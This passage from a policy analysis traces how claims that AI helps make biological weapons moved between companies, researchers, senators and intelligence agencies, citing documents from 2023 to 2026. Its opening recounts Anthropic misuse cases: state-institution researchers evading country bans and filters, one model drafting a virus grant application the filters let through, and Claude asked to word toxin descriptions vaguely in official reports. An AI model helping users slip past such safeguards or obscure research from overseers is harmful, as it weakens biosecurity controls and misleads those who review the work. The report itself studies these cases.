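Another researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how an animal virus adapts to mammals. Safeguards on Anthropic's stronger models limited this person to some of its weakest ones, and the company judged that the help was mainly clerical. In a third case, a customer of a reseller had the far more capable Opus 5 draft an entire grant application in about an hour. The filters allowed this because the application was about weakening a virus, but the same knowledge could also help someone preserve or strengthen the trait being weakened.

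The last two researchers worked on venoms and toxins in state-supported programmes, mostly with medical aims. The filters hardly interfered, because Anthropic had built them to keep novices away from known weapons, not to judge original research by experts. One of these researchers asked Claude to describe the toxins vaguely in official progress reports. The researcher may have been hiding a secret purpose or guarding unpublished work.

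The cases are good evidence that scientists in state institutions want American AI for sensitive research and will evade controls to get it, but weak evidence of weapons programmes. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to adversary states' institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The company wrote that its cases did not show an imminent AI-assisted biological threat. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, called the situation "incredibly nuanced" in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

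Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reports one case, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative describes as a user trying to create a guide to developing a biological weapon. As described, this comes closer to an open statement of purpose than anything Anthropic found, but the Initiative's commentary doesn't say who the user was or whether they had the means to follow such a guide. None of Anthropic's five cases involved an extremist group.

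Most of this fits the Defense Intelligence Agency's concern with skilled users in adversary states better than it fits the popular image of a terrorist with a chatbot. It does not independently confirm the agency's judgement, because a company that bans whole countries will find people from those countries evading the ban. Anthropic shared its findings on the first platform with government authorities in May 2026, two months after that year's ATA, so the 2027 edition will be the first in which the agencies could have used them.

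### Did the official wording lag?

The argument that the official wording lagged rests mainly on timing. In 2025, companies changed how they released their most advanced products because of biological risk, and that July the White House acknowledged the link between AI and pathogens. By February 2026 an international panel had published a detailed account of the evidence. A month later, the agencies issued the same list of worrying technologies they had issued since 2023, and it still did not include AI. On this view, an annual report with inherited wording cannot keep up with models that improve every few months. The delay could be harmful because vaccines, DNA screening and trained staff all take years to prepare.

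The case for restraint rests on how people performed in the laboratory. Informed forecasters wrongly expected AI to more than double beginners' success there, and anyone who inferred the threat directly from models' test scores would have made the same mistake. There is still no public case of anyone using AI to produce a biological weapon. The agencies also had the precedent of Iraq, where they had mistaken what was possible for what existed. If practical skill and intent limit attackers, a model's score on a virology test is a poor guide to the chance of an attack.

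The second argument is a convincing reason not to write that AI "probably will enable" amateurs to make weapons. But it does not justify leaving AI out altogether, because the agencies did not hold other technologies to the same standard. They cited no trial, attempt or plot to support their 2026 sentence on biotechnology, and by then there was more public evidence about AI than they had required for that sentence.

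Adding "AI" to the old list would have met the complaint about delay but told readers little. The evidence available in March 2026 supported a more useful statement, that AI very likely gave beginners a little help with laboratory work and could help skilled people more. The agencies could also have said whether they knew of anyone seeking that help for a weapon, which only they could report.

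## How the assessments were used as authority

Advocates of new laws on AI and biological weapons have sometimes invoked the US intelligence community (IC), but they have rarely had an IC judgement to quote. Of ten documents from 2023 to 2026 that spread the claim or relied on it, only two, a letter by four senators and the bill that followed it, name the IC among their main grounds. The technology and weapons passages of the annual assessment the senators cited do not connect AI with biological weapons. The other eight draw mainly on AI companies, researchers and former officials.

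### What ten documents gave as their grounds

On 18 July 2023 Senators Edward Markey, a Democrat, and Ted Budd, a Republican, introduced two bills that would have made the health department assess the risks of AI. Their announcement, *Sens. Markey, Budd Announce Legislation to Assess Health Security Risks of AI* (Office of Senator Markey, 2023), refers to "increasing warnings" that AI might let people with limited technical knowledge design chemical or biological weapons, but does not identify anyone who had given one. Four organisations outside government endorsed the assessment bill: the Institute for Progress, the Federation of American Scientists, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the health security centre at Johns Hopkins University. The text of that bill, the *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* (U.S. Senate, 2023), sets out the health department's duties but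 contains no findings about the threat.

A week later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, presented his company's own research to senators. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, described a six-month study with biosecurity experts. The study found that AI systems could fill in some of the harder steps in making a weapon, but "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from this, he saw a substantial risk that AI would fill in all of them within two to three years unless developers added safeguards. He described the findings only in very general terms, so outsiders could not check them.

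The Future of Life Institute (2024), which campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, used older material in its February 2024 paper. It relied on the drug company's experiment with toxic molecules and argued that COVID-19 had "crystallized" the threat of future pandemics.

The AI companies' safety frameworks need no outside authority. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, describes such a framework as a set of if-then commitments, under which the company must have certain safeguards in place if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability. The company usually does the testing that determines whether the model has that ability. Carnegie's worked example is a model that could guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. By then sixteen companies had announced plans for such frameworks.

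The claim also appeared in legal scholarship, in a much stronger form. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) adopted Amodei's division of AI risks into near, medium and long term, and cited two think tanks and an academic paper on the biology. Amodei had described a risk that would arise without safeguards, whereas Abiri wrote that deregulation "puts bioweapon capabilities in everyone's hands" in the medium term.

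Three documents show where the evidence was coming from by 2026. In a report for Harvard's Belfer Center, Sherwood-Randall and colleagues open by claiming that capabilities once limited to state programmes are "increasingly available to new actors", partly because of AI. They consulted scholars, current and former senior officials, and companies. The Nuclear Threat Initiative began with misuse reports from Anthropic and Google, and urged Presidents Trump and Xi to act "if the reports from AI companies are correct". Panjabi, the former White House biosecurity official, relied on cases reported by Anthropic and a warning from Bill Gates.

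Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King gave the longest list of official sources in a letter to colleagues on 16 April 2024 (U.S. Senate, 2024). In December, Romney and his allies turned the letter's proposals into a bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (U.S. Senate, 2024).

| Document | Date | Main grounds given for the threat | Kind of source |
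|---|---|---|---|
| Markey–Budd bills, as announced by Senator Markey's office | July 2023 | unnamed "increasing warnings"; four endorsements | researchers and advocates |
| Testimony of Amodei | July 2023 | Anthropic's own study; officials' reactions to it; earlier testimony by the head of RAND | company |
| Paper by the Future of Life Institute | February 2024 | the drug company's experiment; COVID-19 | academic work |
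| Letter on the U.S. Senate website | April 2024 | the 2023 Annual Threat Assessment; a Homeland Security intelligence assessment; reports and testimony from other departments; research | intelligence, departments, academic work |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (U.S. Senate) | December 2024 | the letter's list of government bodies, without footnotes | as in the letter |
| Companies' safety frameworks, as explained by the Carnegie Endowment | 2023 onwards | tests of the companies' own models | company |
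| Article by Abiri | 2025 | Amodei's testimony; think tanks; an academic paper | company, academic work |
| Report by Sherwood-Randall and colleagues | August 2026 | consultation with scholars, officials and companies | mixed |
| Commentary from the Nuclear Threat Initiative | September 2026 | misuse reports by Anthropic and Google | company |
| Article by Panjabi | October 2026 | Anthropic's misuse cases; Bill Gates | company, private individual |

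By 2026 there was a better intelligence source, the Defense Intelligence Agency's May 2025 statement to Congress that AI tools were improving adversaries' capabilities in biology. None of the three documents from 2026 uses that judgement as one of its main grounds.

### Checking the senators' footnotes

The four senators wanted the government to license the most advanced AI models. As evidence of the danger, they named eight bodies that, directly or through senior officials, had "underscored" that advanced AI poses risks, including the development of biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. The list includes the Pentagon and the intelligence community, and it looks like near-unanimous official agreement.

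The senators cited the 2023 Annual Threat Assessment (ATA) for the IC's view. Haines had submitted it to the Senate Armed Services Committee as a written statement. The passage closest to a warning about AI and disease names AI and biotechnology as fields moving too fast for governments to "prevent dangerous outcomes". The paragraph on biological weapons lists four technologies, but AI is not one of them. The agencies had not combined the two passages into such a warning, though a reader could.

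The senators overlooked a more useful source, the 2024 edition, which the agencies published five weeks before the senators sent the letter. Its half-sentence on AI and "new chemical weapons" would have supported the word "chemical" in the letter, but not "biological". Most of the letter's footnotes give a last-visited date in February 2024, so the research was probably finished before the new edition came out.

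The list's only other intelligence source is Christine Abizaid, then director of the National Counterterrorism Center, part of ODNI. The footnote cites her testimony at a hearing on 31 October 2023, without a page number. Her written statement for that hearing was *Annual Threat Assessment to the Homeland* (Abizaid, 2023), a title easily confused with that of the IC's annual report. It discussed Hamas, ISIS, al-Qa'ida, Iran and lone attackers, but not AI. She did not mention AI in her opening remarks either, according to Rev's *Senate Homeland Security Committee Hearing Part 1 Transcript*. She may have mentioned it later, in reply to a question, but the senators quoted nothing from her.

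Some of the other sources cited offer better support. The Pentagon's biodefence review connected AI with biological and chemical dangers. The clearest statement came from Rick Stevens, a senior scientist at Argonne National Laboratory, who testified in September 2023 that "a small group working in secret" with powerful enough AI could one day develop a new chemical, biological or cyber threat. Stevens was giving a scientist's forecast and did not present it as an intelligence finding.

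Two of the eight names also overlap, because Argonne is part of the Department of Energy. The senators cited testimony that both gave at a single hearing. Their source for the State Department was a report by its panel of outside advisers. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, also on the list, published its report in 2021, before chatbots were widely used.

Further down, the senators did quote the intelligence office of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), crediting it with a warning that the intersection of AI and biotechnology could result in "the deliberate and incidental creation" of new dangers to public health. The quoted words come from DHS's *Homeland Threat Assessment 2024* (2023), which refers to the creation of "novel chemical compounds". The senators left out the chemicals and put the quotation at the start of a paragraph that goes on to discuss biological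 weapons. Such compounds would endanger public health, so the paraphrase is not exactly false, but few readers would guess that the analysts had been writing about chemistry.

The senators cited good research on the biological threat, a 2023 RAND publication on AI and biological attacks, but again it was not the newest. They did not mention RAND's more reassuring results from January 2024, which had been out for three months. They admitted that a determined person could already find much of the information online, and suggested that the greater risk was a single tool that gathers it for non-experts. That argument is fair, but it was the senators' own and not an agency's finding.

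The letter's strongest term of likelihood comes from the UK's science department, which had written that frontier AI will "almost certainly" keep lowering barriers for less sophisticated attackers. The passage covers cyber attacks and disinformation as well as weapons, so it doesn't show how likely the department thought this was for biological weapons alone.

### From a footnote to a finding of Congress

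The December bill repeats the letter's sentence about the government bodies almost word for word, under the heading "Congress finds the following", but omits the footnotes. It changes "including the development of" weapons to "including through enabling the development of" them, and adds radiological weapons to the list. Nothing in the bill suggests that its sponsors had obtained a new intelligence judgement in the eight months between the letter and the bill.

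The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. If it had passed, later writers could have cited a federal law for the claim that the IC had warned about AI enabling biological weapons, although the law would have given no reference for checking it.

The bill also finds that a Senate subcommittee heard testimony in September 2023 about extreme risks from AI. The bill's sponsors had helped to produce that evidence. Maggie Hassan, a co-sponsor, chaired the hearing, and in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-136* she thanked Romney and his staff for working with her on it. Her opening remarks, in the record published by the Senate Homeland Security Committee, already referred to "the ability of AI to help terrorists" develop unconventional weapons. Legislators often arrange such hearings, and the witnesses were free to disagree, but the hearing and the bill do not represent two separate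 groups reaching the same view.

The sponsors' press releases are more cautiously worded than the documents they announce. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Reed's office, attributes the concern to experts in government, industry and academia, who believe that AI "could one day" help in making such weapons. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Hassan's office, uses nearly the same sentence for the bill. Neither sentence mentions the intelligence agencies, though both mention industry, which is missing from the corresponding sentence in the letter.

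### Former officials, private briefings and government tests

An intelligence agency's reputation can support a claim even when nobody quotes the agency. The easiest way to use it this way is to treat a topic's listing in an official report as a warning. The senators' letter did so on the basis of one ATA sentence that mentioned both AI and biotechnology. Taylor (2024), in *Threat of Novel Tech Featured in Annual US Intelligence Report*, read the next edition in much the same way.

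Former officials' old posts give their statements authority. When DHS released its fact sheet on AI and weapons in April 2024, a former acting head of the department's intelligence office told Good Morning America's website that terrorists "can use AI to acquire the instructions" for weapons of mass destruction. At the time, the DHS official in charge of the subject was saying that AI had not yet made such weapons easier to create. Both statements can be true, because instructions are only part of making a weapon. But the audience would naturally have taken the former official's statement as the view of someone who had seen the intelligence.

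Jason Matheny is a more influential example. He once directed IARPA, the research agency within ODNI, and later headed RAND. Amodei told senators in 2023 that Matheny had raised similar concerns in testimony that March. The senators' 2024 letter cites RAND's research and the testimony of Jeff Alstott, who also worked there. It also cites the 2021 AI commission, on which Matheny had served. In 2026 he was one of the advisers to Sherwood-Randall and colleagues. None of this is improper, and Matheny has long experience of the subject. But IARPA funds research and does not assess threats, so his former post does not make his opinion, or RAND's, an intelligence judgement.

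Panjabi also drew on his time in government, but his argument does not depend on his having worked at the White House. He recalled a night in 2023 when bird flu killed a girl in a Cambodian village after infecting her father. The national security adviser asked whether to brief the president at once. Panjabi advised waiting, because officials had agreed beforehand that sustained spread between people would signal an emergency, and they had not seen it. He wants similar triggers for AI. One would be evidence that someone without advanced training had used AI to solve laboratory problems that once needed an expert's judgement.

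Private briefings are the hardest route to trace. In the summer of 2023, Amodei offered one to any interested senator and wrote that he and his colleagues had recently briefed officials and research institutes, "all of whom found our results disquieting". No intelligence agency is publicly known to have briefed legislators on AI and biology in this way. Some may have done so, since the intelligence committees routinely meet in private, and such a briefing could have persuaded a senator more than any published report.

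Government testing gives a company's claims some official authority. The joint American and British reports on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in late 2024 are the clearest example. A company can fairly cite such a report as evidence that it let outsiders examine its product, but not as evidence that the intelligence agencies expect an attack.

### One claim, from a company to the government and back

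The claim that AI would let untrained people make biological weapons shows a milder form of the circular sourcing that the WMD Commission found in reporting on Iraq. Amodei's version can be partly traced through the public record.

Amodei's testimony is partly circular. Anthropic studied its model and showed the results to officials, who were worried. Amodei then reported their worry to the Senate as a reason to take the results seriously. The officials may have been well able to judge the study, and some may have known things the company did not. But as far as the testimony shows, they were reacting to Anthropic's evidence and had brought none of their own.

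After the hearing, Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023) reported concern from both parties. According to the Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing*, Amodei told the senators that the problem was "a grave threat to U.S. national security". Amodei is a businessman, but his wording sounds like an intelligence judgement.

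Three months later President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which defined a dangerous model partly by whether it substantially lowered the barrier for non-experts. The definition did not cite Amodei, and many other people had made the same argument. The next day Alejandro Mayorkas, the homeland security secretary, cited the order as authority when he asked senators to renew the legal powers of his weapons office. According to the transcript published by Rev, he argued that letting them expire would make it harder to guard against the use of AI in biological weapons, "as President Biden charged us with doing yesterday". The order gave his department that task but contained no evidence that the danger had grown.

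Researchers treated the order in a similar way. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI on the Deliberate Biological Threat Landscape* (January 2024) begins with the "perception" that AI could increase biological risk. Its next sentence refers to the order, which required an assessment of how this might happen. "Perception" is a careful word, but many readers would take a presidential order, and then academic papers responding to it, as signs that somebody had established the risk.

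The last documented stage is the DHS report of April 2024, for which officials consulted all the major AI developers. By then, those developers were writing safety frameworks around the same danger that Biden had defined. The similarity does not prove that they copied it from the government, since both could have taken it from the warnings of early 2023, and the companies also had their own tests to consider. The public record shows a claim passing from a company to the government, but it does not show companies citing the government's documents as proof of that claim.

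Some of the evidence was independent. RAND's experiment was reassuring, and the DHS officials also consulted people outside the companies and came away less worried than they had expected. The laboratory trial with beginners and the tests in which AI models outscored virologists came later. The main difference from Iraq, where the agencies had no reliable way to check the story for years, is that anyone with money and a laboratory can test whether AI helps people. Several groups have done so, but their results had little influence on the documents of 2023 and 2024, partly because most of the results did not exist yet.

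As far as outsiders can tell, none of the evidence was secret intelligence. The method note in the DHS intelligence office's assessment mentions "insights" from the wider intelligence community, but it lists them alongside insights from the rest of the department and other interested parties, and does not connect any of them to the passage on AI and chemicals.

### Who made the threat credible?

The best case for the intelligence agencies starts with politicians' choice to cite them. Romney and his colleagues had plenty of other sources but still listed the agencies, presumably because doing so would impress other senators. The agencies had also been warning about biological weapons for decades, so a claim that AI would make them easier to build did not seem far-fetched. In 2023 they added that the world's poor response to COVID-19 "may inspire some adversaries" to consider such weapons,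 according to the text Haines submitted. The most persuasive material may be classified.

That case explains why biological weapons in general seemed a serious subject, but it explains much less about AI. If the senators had deleted both intelligence sources from their list of eight, they would still have had the Pentagon, Argonne and a page of research, and their argument about biology would have been the same. Deleting the quotation from the DHS intelligence office would have been a greater loss, but it concerned chemicals. Secret briefings can't be ruled out, but the possibility deserves little weight. A legislator who had heard a strong classified judgement would have had good reason to press for a public version, and the agencies have published only the Defense Intelligence Agency's modest one.

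The argument that the companies were responsible is stronger. Amodei's testimony produced headlines about a biological attack, and a few months later an executive order addressed the same danger. Only the companies could say what their unreleased models could do. By 2026 outside experts were basing their arguments directly on company reports, and Panjabi noted that Anthropic's chief executive had gone to the UN Security Council to ask for a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. A company's warning about its own product is also unusually believable because it seems to go against the company's interests. Such a warning can still serve those interests, since fear of a technology also advertises its power, and strict rules may be easier for a large company to meet than for its smaller competitors.

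The dates suggest that AI companies were not the first to raise the biological threat. Markey and Budd introduced their bills a week before Amodei testified, and Matheny had spoken to the Senate more than four months before that. The senators' letter cites no AI company for the biological threat, possibly because the senators were proposing to regulate those companies and wanted sources that nobody could call self-interested. But Amodei had been briefing officials before he testified, so his company could have contributed to the unnamed warnings behind the Markey–Budd bills.

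Biosecurity researchers probably shaped the argument itself. Their organisations endorsed the first bills, and they helped Anthropic with the study that Amodei described, so even the company's evidence was partly theirs. They also had an established audience in Congress. Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told senators in November 2023 that his centre had founded a bipartisan group on Capitol Hill for pandemic preparedness in 2020. By then the group had held more than 20 sessions. The centre had also hosted discussions that helped the Pentagon choose the questions for its biodefence review, which the senators later cited. Some of what looks like official authority in the letter therefore began as researchers' advice.

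The researchers could not have done this alone, because they could access the companies' most advanced models only with the companies' permission. They had also warned about gene editing and synthetic DNA for years before chatbots became popular, with far less effect on legislators.

COVID-19 probably did more to make legislators receptive to warnings about AI and biological weapons than to persuade them that AI increased the danger. It gave them direct experience of what a new virus could do, and many had come to suspect that a laboratory had released it. At the October 2023 hearing, Senator Rand Paul called research that makes viruses more dangerous "as dangerous as nuclear weapons", according to Rev's *Senate Homeland Security Committee Hearing Part 2 Transcript* (2023). He was talking about laboratories in Wuhan and elsewhere, and did not discuss AI in that exchange. His concern shows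 how the pandemic could make someone fear engineered disease without making them fear chatbots. The pandemic also began three years before the Senate became alarmed about AI and biology, while ChatGPT appeared only eight months before, which suggests that the pandemic was not the main cause of that alarm.

These explanations are largely compatible. Researchers had worked out the danger, companies said their products were bringing it closer, and legislators who had just lived through a pandemic were ready to believe them. Government departments then wrote the claim into official documents. Before 2025, the intelligence agencies' main public contribution was a name on a list attached to a report that did not make the claim. After May 2025, the Defense Intelligence Agency offered an actual judgement, but by then advocates had the companies' test results and misuse cases, which were more detailed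 and easier to quote.
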